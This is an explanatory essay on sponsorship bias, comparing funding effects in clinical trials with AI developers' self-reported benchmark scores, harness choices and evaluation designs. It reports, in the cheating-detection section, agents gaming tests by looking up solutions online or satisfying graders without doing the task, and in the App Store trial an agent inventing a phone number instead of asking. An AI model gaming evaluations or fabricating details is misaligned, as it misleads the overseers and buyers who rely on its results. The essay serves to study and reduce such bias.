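Other researchers report an odds ratio, which usually looks more dramatic. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 trials, 409 of which had some company funding. They recorded whether each trial's conclusion favoured the sponsor's treatment.

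| Funding | Favoured the sponsor | Did not | Share favourable | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 279 | 24 | 92.1% | 11.6 to 1 |
| Industry and other sources | 85 | 21 | 80.2% | 4.0 to 1 |

Results were favourable in 92.1% of the trials that industry alone paid for and 80.2% of those with mixed funding, which gives a relative risk of 1.15. The odds, meaning the number of favourable trials for each unfavourable one, were 11.6 and 4.0, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. Both ratios are correct, but a reader who takes 2.9 to mean "2.9 times as often" will badly overestimate the difference. The gap is easier to see among the unfavourable results, which made up 8% of the trials that industry alone paid for and 20% of those with mixed funding.

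Siena and colleagues say their results do not necessarily prove bias. They compared trials with two kinds of industry funding, so their figures don't show how either group differs from independent trials.

The effect of industry funding varies between fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid. In surgery, five studies found a link between industry funding and positive outcomes and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*.

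The most important contrary evidence comes from *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), which compared commercially funded trials with others that address the same medical question, using 2,725 trials in all. It divided the treatment's odds ratio in the commercially funded trials by its odds ratio in the others, so a figure below 1 means that the commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit. The result was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with funding having no effect.

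Separating funding from control changed the result. The estimate was 1.06 in studies that measured only whether a company had paid, but in studies that measured whether the funder could influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. The second group is closer to the case of a developer that runs its own benchmark, because the developer controls the whole test.

Some of the same researchers have built a larger database, COMFIT, with 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding in general, based on about a fifth of the data. An effect of this size is compatible with Cochrane's 1.27, since a slightly larger measured benefit can turn many borderline trials into favourable ones.

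### Why sponsored drugs do better

Industry-funded trials may report better results simply because companies pay for trials of better products. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. The industry trials tended to come later in a drug's development, when researchers already had more reason to think the drug worked.

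Companies can also choose an easy question or a weak comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Few of these trials could have shown that a rival's drug was better.

In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 67% of the others. What the treatment was tested against may explain part of this gap, which was smaller both among trials against an active treatment (85% and 71%) and among trials against a placebo or no treatment (89% and 80%). Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but splitting the trials left fewer in each group, so a real difference would have been harder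 to detect.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these explanations by using the fact that different funders often test the same two psychiatric drugs against each other. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three with other funding.

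In trials that the maker of paroxetine sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials it did not sponsor, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The drug's lead was therefore 14 points larger in the sponsored trials.

In the 509 published trials Oostrom studied, a drug outperformed the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's maker increased that lead by 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average. Oostrom confirmed that companies test better drugs and pick weaker competitors, but neither practice can explain this increase because she compared trials of the same drugs.

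Differences in dose, trial length and patients accounted for about 4% of the effect, though that estimate is very uncertain. Missing trials seem to matter much more. Adding the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the effect by 20%. The effect fell by about 90% under the assumptions that companies and other funders ran four trials for every one in the data and that the missing trials resembled the known unpublished ones.

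That last figure is a rough estimate, but it fits the Cochrane review's finding that standard checks of trial quality did not explain the funding effect. Sponsored trials were better than others at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A set of published trials can be misleading even if each trial is sound.

Oostrom also found a larger effect when comparing trials funded by different companies (83%) than when the comparison included trials without a sponsor (39%). This makes sense if each company's trials favor its own drug. Two AI developers that publish tests of each other's models are in much the same position.

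### AI products that look for fractures

Medical AI provides a small test of the funding effect on software. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of programs that look for broken bones in X-rays. Fifteen of these studies tested a program working alone, and the product's maker or another company had funded four of the fifteen.

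| | Four industry-funded studies | Eleven other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of fractures found) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.94) |
| Specificity (share of healthy X-rays cleared) | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.90) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) |

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a fracture. At the funded studies' rates, the program misses 12 fractures and raises 112 false alarms, compared with 22 and 80 at the other studies' rates. The funded studies' rates look better to someone worried about missed fractures, but they mean more mistakes overall (124 rather than 102). A maker can produce this pattern by setting the program to flag an X-ray on weaker evidence, without making it better at telling which X-rays show a fracture.

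Fifteen studies are too few to show whether funding contributed to the difference. The intervals overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. A rough calculation from their intervals puts the funded studies' sensitivity between 2 points lower and 12 points higher, and their specificity between 9 points lower and 1 point higher.

A few unusual results can also shift an average of eleven studies. The lowest sensitivity, 42%, came from an independent study of chest X-rays that used CT reports as its answer key. The next lowest, 72%, came from an independent study that used CT images. A CT scan can reveal fractures that nobody can see on an X-ray, so these two studies could count missed fractures that most of the others could not. The funded and independent studies also covered different products. All the funded studies in the review, including two that did not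 test the program alone, covered two products, while the independent ones covered four.

### What is known about language models

In language technology, researchers have counted conflicts of interest but have not shown how they affect results. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) searched for company names in the author affiliations of 58,687 papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals. They found at least one industry author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.7% of all the papers came entirely from industry.

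Affiliation is a rough guide to who has a stake in a result. The count misses university teams that receive company grants or free computing, and it includes company employees whose papers have nothing to do with their employer's products. Bosten and Kleinberg also point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the conferences, does not require conflict-of-interest statements, so readers often lack the information needed to study funding.

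No published study appears to have tested whether the same language model or agent scores higher on the same task when its developer pays for or runs the test. The Copilot and METR trials had opposite results, but they differed in so many ways besides the funder that they can't show whether funding made a difference. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) warns of possible sponsorship bias in GitHub-funded studies of Copilot.

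The nearest thing to a direct test is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to compare. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than 5%.

That is a lot of disagreement, but the count doesn't show whether developers reported the higher scores. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. In a broader count in the same paper, which covered every pairing with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% disagreed by that much.

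Agent benchmarks had the highest share of results that only the developer had reported, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. None of the agent results came with both an evaluation plan and a statement of the evaluation's limits. Even if an outsider got a different score, they could rarely tell why from the public record.

### Epoch's check of developers' scores

The best evidence against widespread score inflation comes from Epoch AI, which compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The comparison covered the best model Epoch had tested from each of eight developers.

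| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

Mistral had not published a score for the eighth model, Mistral Large, so Epoch's result was compared with a third party's, which was 2.7 points lower. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

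Six of the seven developers' own scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a small bias. Epoch's test could also easily miss a small bias, because its standard errors are about as large as you would expect if each side had drawn a different set of 198 questions, when in fact both used the same set. Comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive. Still, the table makes a large bias on this benchmark unlikely.

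*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found little sign of gaming. It compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models looked only slightly more capable on the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the first group included any benchmark that a developer had reported even once, which is a rough way to identify the tests that developers train for.

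A developer can adjust little when testing a model on GPQA, because everyone uses the same questions and answer key, and the model's answer is a single letter. An agent's score also depends on the harness, the budget, the time limit, the computer and often a human or AI grader. Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, more than thirty times the average difference in Epoch's table. Two honest testers could easily report scores that far apart, and a developer that wanted a flattering score would only have to pick the better harness.

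A match on GPQA is weak evidence about other tests. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score was within Epoch's margin of error, but in the same launch Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score from a version of the model that people could not download.

Even with a fixed set of questions, a tester who writes the prompt has some influence over the score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most of the models, the reported score was above the median that the researchers found across a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

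### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A developer's favourable result has the same possible explanations as a drug company's. Its agent may be better, the tasks may suit it, the rival may be weak or badly set up, or the developer may have withheld worse results. Comparisons with rivals are particularly weak. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only eight reran the rival models under one set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports.

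Oostrom's method would work for agents. Take two agents, A and B, and have both A's developer and an independent evaluator test the same versions on the same tasks. Then:

funding effect = (A's lead when its developer runs the test) − (A's lead when the independent evaluator runs it).

Suppose A's developer reports 70% for A and 60% for B, while the independent evaluator gets 66% and 62%. A scores higher in both tests, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 4, so the funding effect is 6 points. Both tests used the same two agents and the same tasks, so a better product, easier tasks or a weaker rival can't explain those 6 points.

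The independent evaluator could then repeat the test with the developer's settings for both agents. If A's lead rises to 9 points, the settings explain 5 of the 6 points. The last point could be due to chance or to the developer publishing the best of several runs. The evaluator could tell which only from a full list of the developer's runs, including the unpublished ones.

One pair of agents would not be enough. If each of the four original scores varies by 1.5 points from run to run, as is typical for programming agents, the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, half the size of the effect in the example. Averaging over 25 independent pairs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.6 points.

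*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matched 824 scores that Artificial Analysis had measured in its own harness with developers' scores for the same models on thirteen benchmarks. A researcher could already use these matched scores to check whether developers' scores are higher on average. Explaining any difference would require new runs, at least for agents, because the published results rarely include the settings.

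## Which evaluation designs reduce the bias?

Biases enter an agent's score at different points, so no single design removes them all. A developer can still inflate its score on a test with secret answers by publishing only the best of ten runs, and publishing every run would not correct the score of an agent that has memorised the answers.

| Design | Bias it treats | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
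|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled results, one neutral and one from the provider's harness | A favourable harness that passes for a better model | Twice as many test runs | The choice of tasks |
| Calibrated and disclosed conditions | Crashes and time limits that count as the model's failures | Trial runs with generous resources | Whether the buyer works in those conditions |
| Hidden or fresh tasks | Memorised answers | A steady supply of new tasks, which outsiders can't inspect | Faulty grading |
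| Transcript review | Shortcuts during the test | Reviewers' time and some false alarms | Answers the model learned in training |
| A plan registered in advance, with blind grading | Decisions that evaluators make after seeing the scores | No quiet repairs to a bad plan | A plan that favours one side from the start |
| A few long tasks in real surroundings | Tidy tasks and accidental obstacles | Expert time, and no ranking of agents | How often the agent would succeed |
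| A staged workplace trial | The gap between an agent's score and its effect on people | Months of waiting | Other workplaces and newer agents |

### Two labelled results

ARC Prize followed an older practice in computing when it reported GPT-6 Astra's scores in both a neutral and a provider harness. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes standard tests of computer speed. A company testing a processor gets the test programs as source code and uses a compiler to turn them into machine instructions. Compilers have many options, and the best choice differs from program to program, so SPEC defines two results.

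For the base result, the company must use the same compiler and options for all programs in the same suite and language. For the peak result, it may choose options for each program separately and use data from a trial run to guide the compiler. Every published result needs a base figure, but the peak figure is optional. SPEC (2021) lists an ASUS server at 11.80 base and 12.00 peak, so tuning raised the score by less than 2%, far less than Astra gained from a change of harness.

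SPEC doesn't accept experimental methods or components that customers can't get, unless the company marks the figure as an estimate. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 would have broken that rule. The company must also put the mark next to each estimated number rather than in a footnote. OpenAI used a footnote to disclose the change of harness in its launch table for Astra.

SPEC excludes "benchmark specials" from both base and peak results. These are methods that speed up a test program but would do little for real software. A company can defend a suspect method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written real program by more than 1.75%. The company must compare the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten runs with it off. Evaluators could similarly test whether a harness feature helps on tasks outside the benchmark.

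Companies have broken this kind of rule. In early 2024, SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 results for Intel processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. SPEC said the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one of the test programs. Splitting results into base and peak does not prevent this, because a compiler can apply special treatment for one program under the common options too. Intel's later compiler no longer seemed to contain the optimisation, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example HPE Dell*.

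SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, but it lets competitors check each other's results. If a company announces a result, any SPEC member can request the complete raw file, which the company must supply within ten working days. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and its file shows that it used 50 chips. A rival that scored 999 with 25 chips can then publicize the difference. A similar rule for agents would let Anthropic and OpenAI demand the settings and transcripts behind each other's scores.

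MLPerf, a set of tests for computers that train or run AI models, separates results into a closed and an open division. According to *Benchmark Suite Results* by MLCommons, which organises MLPerf, companies in the closed division must use the same model as the reference version, so that differences in results come from their hardware and software. In the open division, they may use another model or retrain it. An MLCommons review committee oversees submissions, which must include source code for replication and pass compliance tests.

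The rules also cover advertising. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares two results to clearly state any difference in division or version in the main text, table or figure. If AI developers followed this rule, OpenAI could still have compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in its launch table, but it would have had to name both harnesses there.

MLPerf doesn't stop companies from choosing which tests to enter. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022) reported that, by September 2022, only Nvidia had run every closed-division test in every round. Companies can also present open-division results as equivalent to closed-division ones. AMD says in *Accelerating Generative AI* that some of its open-division results met all the closed division's requirements. That may be true, but readers can't check it from the announcement, and the closed division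 exists to verify such claims.

The three schemes differ in what the company may change:

| | Stricter result | Freer result |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC | The company's own compiler, with common options for all programs | Options tuned for each program |
| MLPerf | The company's own hardware and software, with a fixed model | A different or retrained model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize's minimal harness | The provider's general memory features |

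ARC Prize's freer result is closer to SPEC's base than to its peak, because the provider uses the same general features for every game. A peak result would correspond to one from a harness built for a single game, like the one with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew. SPEC's base also leaves the company's own compiler in place, whereas ARC Prize's neutral harness removes part of the software a developer designed for its model. SPEC's example therefore supports having two results, but not treating the neutral one as the model's real score.

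The extra runs are expensive for a nonprofit. At list prices, testing Astra at six effort levels cost about $240,000 in the neutral harness and another $118,000 in the provider harness. ARC Prize promised to report both results when it published the Astra results, but its *Official Testing Policy* says only that it "may report" both. Labels also work only if people keep them, and many news reports dropped them, as did ARC Prize's own overview of results.

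### Fixing the conditions of the test

A test can count a crash or a timeout as a failure of the model. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, tried to prevent this by first running its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the agents should need, then choosing lower settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

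Setting two memory limits instead of one also helps. The floor is the amount the system guarantees each task, and the ceiling is the amount at which it stops the task. In Anthropic's infrastructure experiment, a ceiling of about three times the specified memory prevented most crashes without noticeably making the tasks easier.

Calibration can't settle every dispute about settings. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, and Terminal-Bench's makers had not enabled a longer output limit that might have helped. Results under an eight-hour limit show what an agent can do with plenty of time, but give little evidence of whether it would finish before a customer lost patience.

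The new version also changes the tasks. Its makers repaired 19 and removed eight: two because all the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score, while removing refused ones hides a failure that users may meet. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not comparable. Evaluators can now tell from the version number what to do after a change. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade the old work, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

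For models with downloadable weights, the company that hosts the model is another test condition that can affect the score. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) ran the same Qwen3.6-27B weights through three hosts on 128 office tasks, and the model scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 out of 100. The first host rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed thirteen. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, an eighth of the length it advertised. Each host had only one run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a leaderboard that listed only the model's name could have shown any of the three scores.

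The IB² protocol starts by checking that the host can handle the kind of request the test will send. This check is incomplete. One system passed it but lost points on 24 tasks because its answers were in the wrong format.

SPEC lets a company run each program three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time. If this rule were applied to a programming agent whose score varies by 1.5 points from run to run, the median of three runs would be right on average, while the worse of two would be about 0.8 points too low. The second option requires fewer runs and understates the score, which is the safer error when the tester sells the product. However, a company could still repeat the whole procedure and submit the best result.

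Reporting cost beside the score shows when gains come from a larger budget. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a model with a lower price per token could still cost more to run. But a firm's own costs may differ from those in the test, especially if its tasks are longer or it reuses the same documents.

### Protecting the answers

Hidden tasks are the usual defence against memorised answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't published. Developers' servers still receive the tasks during a test, so the foundation requires developers not to keep the data. It also plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year in case tasks leak. It doesn't allow web search, because an agent's queries could put the tasks online.

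ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. If the semi-private tasks leak, scores on them should rise relative to scores on the public ones. ARC Prize describes a narrowing gap as the warning sign, which fits ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a leak would widen the gap. The method stops working once a model solves nearly everything in both sets.

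Outsiders can't check whether secret tasks are fair. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining individual problems and their tests, which critics can't do with a hidden set. Anyone can check new public tasks, but these stay out of training data only until developers collect the next round. A benchmark can combine the two approaches by publishing a representative sample of its tasks and retiring hidden tasks into the public set each year.

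Hiding the answers doesn't help if an agent takes a shortcut during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old test records for cheating, which its researchers Hamin and Edelman define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators built it. The search found that some agents had looked up solutions online and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

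Each type of cheating that CAISI lists produced a successful result in at most about 0.3% of the records on two public benchmarks. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, the figure was 4.8%. The true rates may be higher, since the search may have missed cases. A rate of 0.3% hardly affects a ranking, but 4.8% is larger than many of the leads that developers advertise.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends several safeguards:

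- Use AI models to flag suspicious transcripts, and have people check what they flag.
- State the rules in the task instructions, and fail attempts that break them.
- Limit internet access to what the task needs.
- Keep agents from changing the files that determine their score, and add checks they can't see.
- Publish transcripts, or at least a sample of them with the test settings.

CAISI found that the AI reviewers worked better when they had the intended solution and examples of what to flag. It also combined the verdicts of several models, because any single model could raise a false alarm. Tighter rules can make a test less realistic. CAISI once told agents not to look up additional information about a software vulnerability, but later decided they should be able to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. It now runs its programming tests offline but allows selected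 websites in cybersecurity tests.

Published transcripts can reveal undocumented differences in test settings. By reading other evaluators' transcripts, CAISI found that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others had not. Transcript review can also show that a score is too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tools as well as the models' own mistakes. Evaluators who look only for cheating will correct errors that raise an agent's score but miss those that lower it.

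### Decisions made before anyone sees the scores

After a test, evaluators still have many small decisions to make. If a connection drops or an answer arrives in the wrong format, they must decide whether to repeat the task, leave it out or count it as a failure. Evaluators who already know the scores may be more forgiving towards the agent they hope will win.

Evaluators can reduce bias by registering a plan before the scored run. The plan fixes the tasks, the settings, the number of runs, the main measure and the rules for leaving anything out. Without one, they could try several reasonable analyses and publish the most favourable. If two agents are equally good and evaluators try five independent analyses, each with a 5% risk of finding a false difference, the chance that at least one finds a false difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Real analyses overlap, so the risk is usually smaller,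 but still above 5%.

In blind grading, graders don't know which agent or person did the work, so they can't favour one unless the style reveals who did it. Including human-made work as a control shows how strict the graders are. METR used both methods in its study of code review by project maintainers.

IB² applies the same idea to retries. The software that decides whether to repeat a task receives a record that omits the right answer, the grader's output and the score. It can detect an empty or malformed response but not a well-formed wrong answer, so it never repeats a task because the answer was wrong. If a retry after a lost connection succeeds, the main score still counts the original failure, and Stenstrom and colleagues report the corrected score separately.

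These decisions changed the ranking of the eleven tested systems. Correcting lost connections raised Kimi K3's score from 72.99 to 76.93 and moved it from eighth place to sixth. Leaving failed responses out of the average would have moved GPT-5.6 Luna from fifth place to first, although it gave no usable answer on 11 of the 128 tasks. A company that used Luna would have to deal with those 11 failures, so they belong in the score.

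Keeping to an evaluation plan can also preserve a bad decision in it. The test required answers in a strict data format with no surrounding text. In 23 cases, a system built from two GLM models put correctly formatted data inside ordinary prose. More tolerant software could have read most of these answers, and the system's overall score of 41.10 might have been higher. Stenstrom and colleagues refused to rescore the answers after seeing the results. They were right to leave the main score alone, but they could have also reported the rescored result and labelled it as unplanned.

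Publishing all runs addresses the problem of evaluators reporting only their best one. Stenstrom and colleagues disclosed the two low scores from the first hosts of Qwen3.6-27B, as well as the 68.27 in their main table. A rival trying to make the model look bad could have published only the low score of 26.12. Outsiders still have to trust that a list of runs is complete, unless the evaluators registered the planned runs somewhere they can't edit.

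### A vendor that tests other companies' systems

IB² also illustrates how far careful procedure can offset a conflict of interest. Its three creators disclose in the paper that they all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and that some of the systems they tested come from competitors. They left out their own company's products and accepted no free computing from the companies they tested. The full test of all eleven systems cost only $245.99.

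Leaving out Iterate's products keeps the evaluation from promoting them but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, as Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge. They developed the tasks while testing Iterate's own systems, so the tasks may suit some designs better than others. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't check whether they do.

The protocol has other gaps:

- Each system had one run, so the results don't show how much a score would change on a second try.
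- There is no human baseline, and Stenstrom and colleagues don't claim that any score is good enough for a purchase.
- They used up the roughly 30% of tasks they had held in reserve, so they have no unseen tasks left to confirm the results.
- They did not tell the developers about the test or let them reply before publication. The makers of the GLM models might have pointed out the formatting problem.
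- They finished their check of the hosts only after two of the three Qwen3.6-27B runs, so part of the procedure came after the results it was supposed to govern.

The top system, GPT-5.6 Sol, led Claude Fable 5 by 0.97 points. When Stenstrom and colleagues repeatedly resampled their tasks, using the same sample for both systems, the 95% interval for the lead ran from −2.13 to 4.26, so they call it a tie. They also decline to divide the top nine systems into tiers, because the boundaries between tiers disappeared under small changes in the analysis. The nine systems still differ, since the first leads the ninth by 20 points and the intervals for 27 of the 36 pairs exclude zero, though these intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons.

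Claiming first place on a lead of 0.97 points would have made a better headline, so the decision not to do so counts in the protocol's favour. Stenstrom and colleagues suggest applying their procedure next to public tasks written by someone else. That would let outsiders inspect the tasks and remove the suspicion that Iterate had shaped them, but it would bring back the risk that models had seen the answers.

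### A few long tasks in real surroundings

For their own open-world evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple breathing-exercise app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The programming was easier than the other steps, which included filling in Apple's forms, publishing a privacy policy, obtaining certificates and waiting for a reviewer.

The agent submitted the app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and a benchmark might have counted them as the agent's failures. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had.

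A pass-or-fail score would have left out most of what the researchers learned. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. Building and submitting the app cost only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

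Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were testing it and would count avoidable requests for help. They suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number. Hiding the test would also have been a problem, because a capable agent might have guessed that it was being tested. They argue that success on a test of ability counts whether or not the agent knows about the test. That argument is much weaker for a test of honesty.

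They recommend that researchers:

- state which ability they are testing;
- record every human intervention and the reason for it;
- analyse the agent's records and publish them;
- watch for problems while the agent is working;
- rehearse the test beforehand;
- report the cost.

Open-world evaluations lack statistical precision, and one success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do, in which case ranking the agents would be meaningless. Test conditions also change. A year later, the agent might find a description of the earlier test online, and Apple might have changed its forms. Researchers choose the task and decide which interventions to excuse, so a developer could use these choices to stage a flattering demonstration. Published records make this harder, but they can be too long for anyone to read in full.

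### Introducing an agent in stages

A workplace trial measures how an agent affects people who use it for their own work, which an open-world evaluation can't do. Such a trial can fail when workers refuse to work without AI, as METR's second trial shows. One way to address this is to give everyone the agent eventually and randomly choose who gets it first.

Suppose an insurer has twelve claims offices. Four offices chosen at random get the agent in March, another four in April and the last four in May. In March the insurer can compare four offices that have the agent with eight that don't, and in April eight with four. Comparing offices within the same month prevents a busy season from being mistaken for an effect of the agent. The insurer should count every claim in every office, including those handled by staff who never open the agent, because it will pay for their access too.

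Staff who know they will get the agent in May have less reason to drop out than those who may never get it. They may still object to waiting, as Microsoft's developers did when they asked for Copilot before the company's experiment had ended.

The design doesn't allow long-term comparisons, since every office has the agent from May onwards. People also need time to learn a new tool, so results from the first weeks may be too low. Staff in different offices talk to each other, and if the waiting offices copy new ways of working, the measured effect will shrink. Twelve offices are a small sample however many people work in them, because everyone in an office has the same manager and handles the same kinds of claim. By the time the insurer has analysed the results, the developer may have replaced the agent.

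### How many tasks a buyer needs

Many buyers will run a simpler trial, giving two agents a sample of their own tasks and counting the successes. The earlier formula for repeated benchmark runs also works for single tasks:

tasks for each agent = 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here δ is the difference the buyer wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the result on one task. If a success counts as 100 points, a failure counts as 0, and the success rate is near 50%, σ is 50 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same 80% chance as before then takes 15.7 × (50 ÷ 10)² ≈ 400 tasks for each agent, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,400.

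These figures are for two agents that work on different tasks. If one agent happens to get easier tasks, it will look better than it is, and the buyer needs a large sample to even this out. Giving both agents the same tasks removes that source of luck. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't favour either, so what matters is how often the results differ:

number of shared tasks ≈ 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) ÷ δ²

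Here *d* is the share of tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds. Both *d* and δ are fractions, so 10 percentage points is 0.1.

| Share of tasks on which only one agent succeeds | Shared tasks to detect 10 points | Shared tasks to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 4,350 |
| 30% | 230 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 150 | 1,740 |

The two agents' results differ on half the tasks if they are independent. In that case, testing both agents on the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of attempts, though the buyer has to collect only half as many tasks. In practice, both agents will usually pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so their results differ on fewer tasks, and sharing tasks can greatly reduce the number of attempts.

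Suppose a buyer gives agents A and B the same 160 tasks. Both succeed on 64 and both fail on 64. Of the other 32, A alone succeeds on 24 and B alone on 8, so A's success rate is 55% and B's is 45%. If the agents were equally good, the 32 tasks should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur less than 1% of the time. If the agents had the same success rates on two separate sets of 160 tasks, the 10-point difference would not be statistically significant.

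Stenstrom and colleagues already gave both leading systems the same 128 tasks. Judging by the width of their interval, they would need about 2,800 similar tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of 0.97 points. Rerunning the 128 tasks would reduce the noise between runs, but it couldn't show whether the lead would hold on other tasks.

Checking the agents' work may cost the buyer more than the agents themselves. At 20 minutes per result, checking 400 tasks for each of two agents takes about 267 hours, while checking 150 tasks that both agents attempt takes 100. A buyer who can afford only the smaller trial should decide beforehand to treat a lead of a few points as a tie and, in that case, choose the cheaper agent.

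## Who checks the results, and what keeps them independent?

Few buyers can run a trial that large, so most rely on tests run by others. The label "third-party" doesn't specify who paid for the work, who supplied the model or who could have blocked a bad result from being published. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes the researcher Rumman Chowdhury's objection that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Using an outside evaluator solves only part of that problem if the company controls the evaluator's income or access.

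### Ties between evaluators and developers

The most obvious tie between an evaluator and an AI company is payment. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as the first firm to place evaluators inside the company. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code, so a harsh report could strain both business relationships. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

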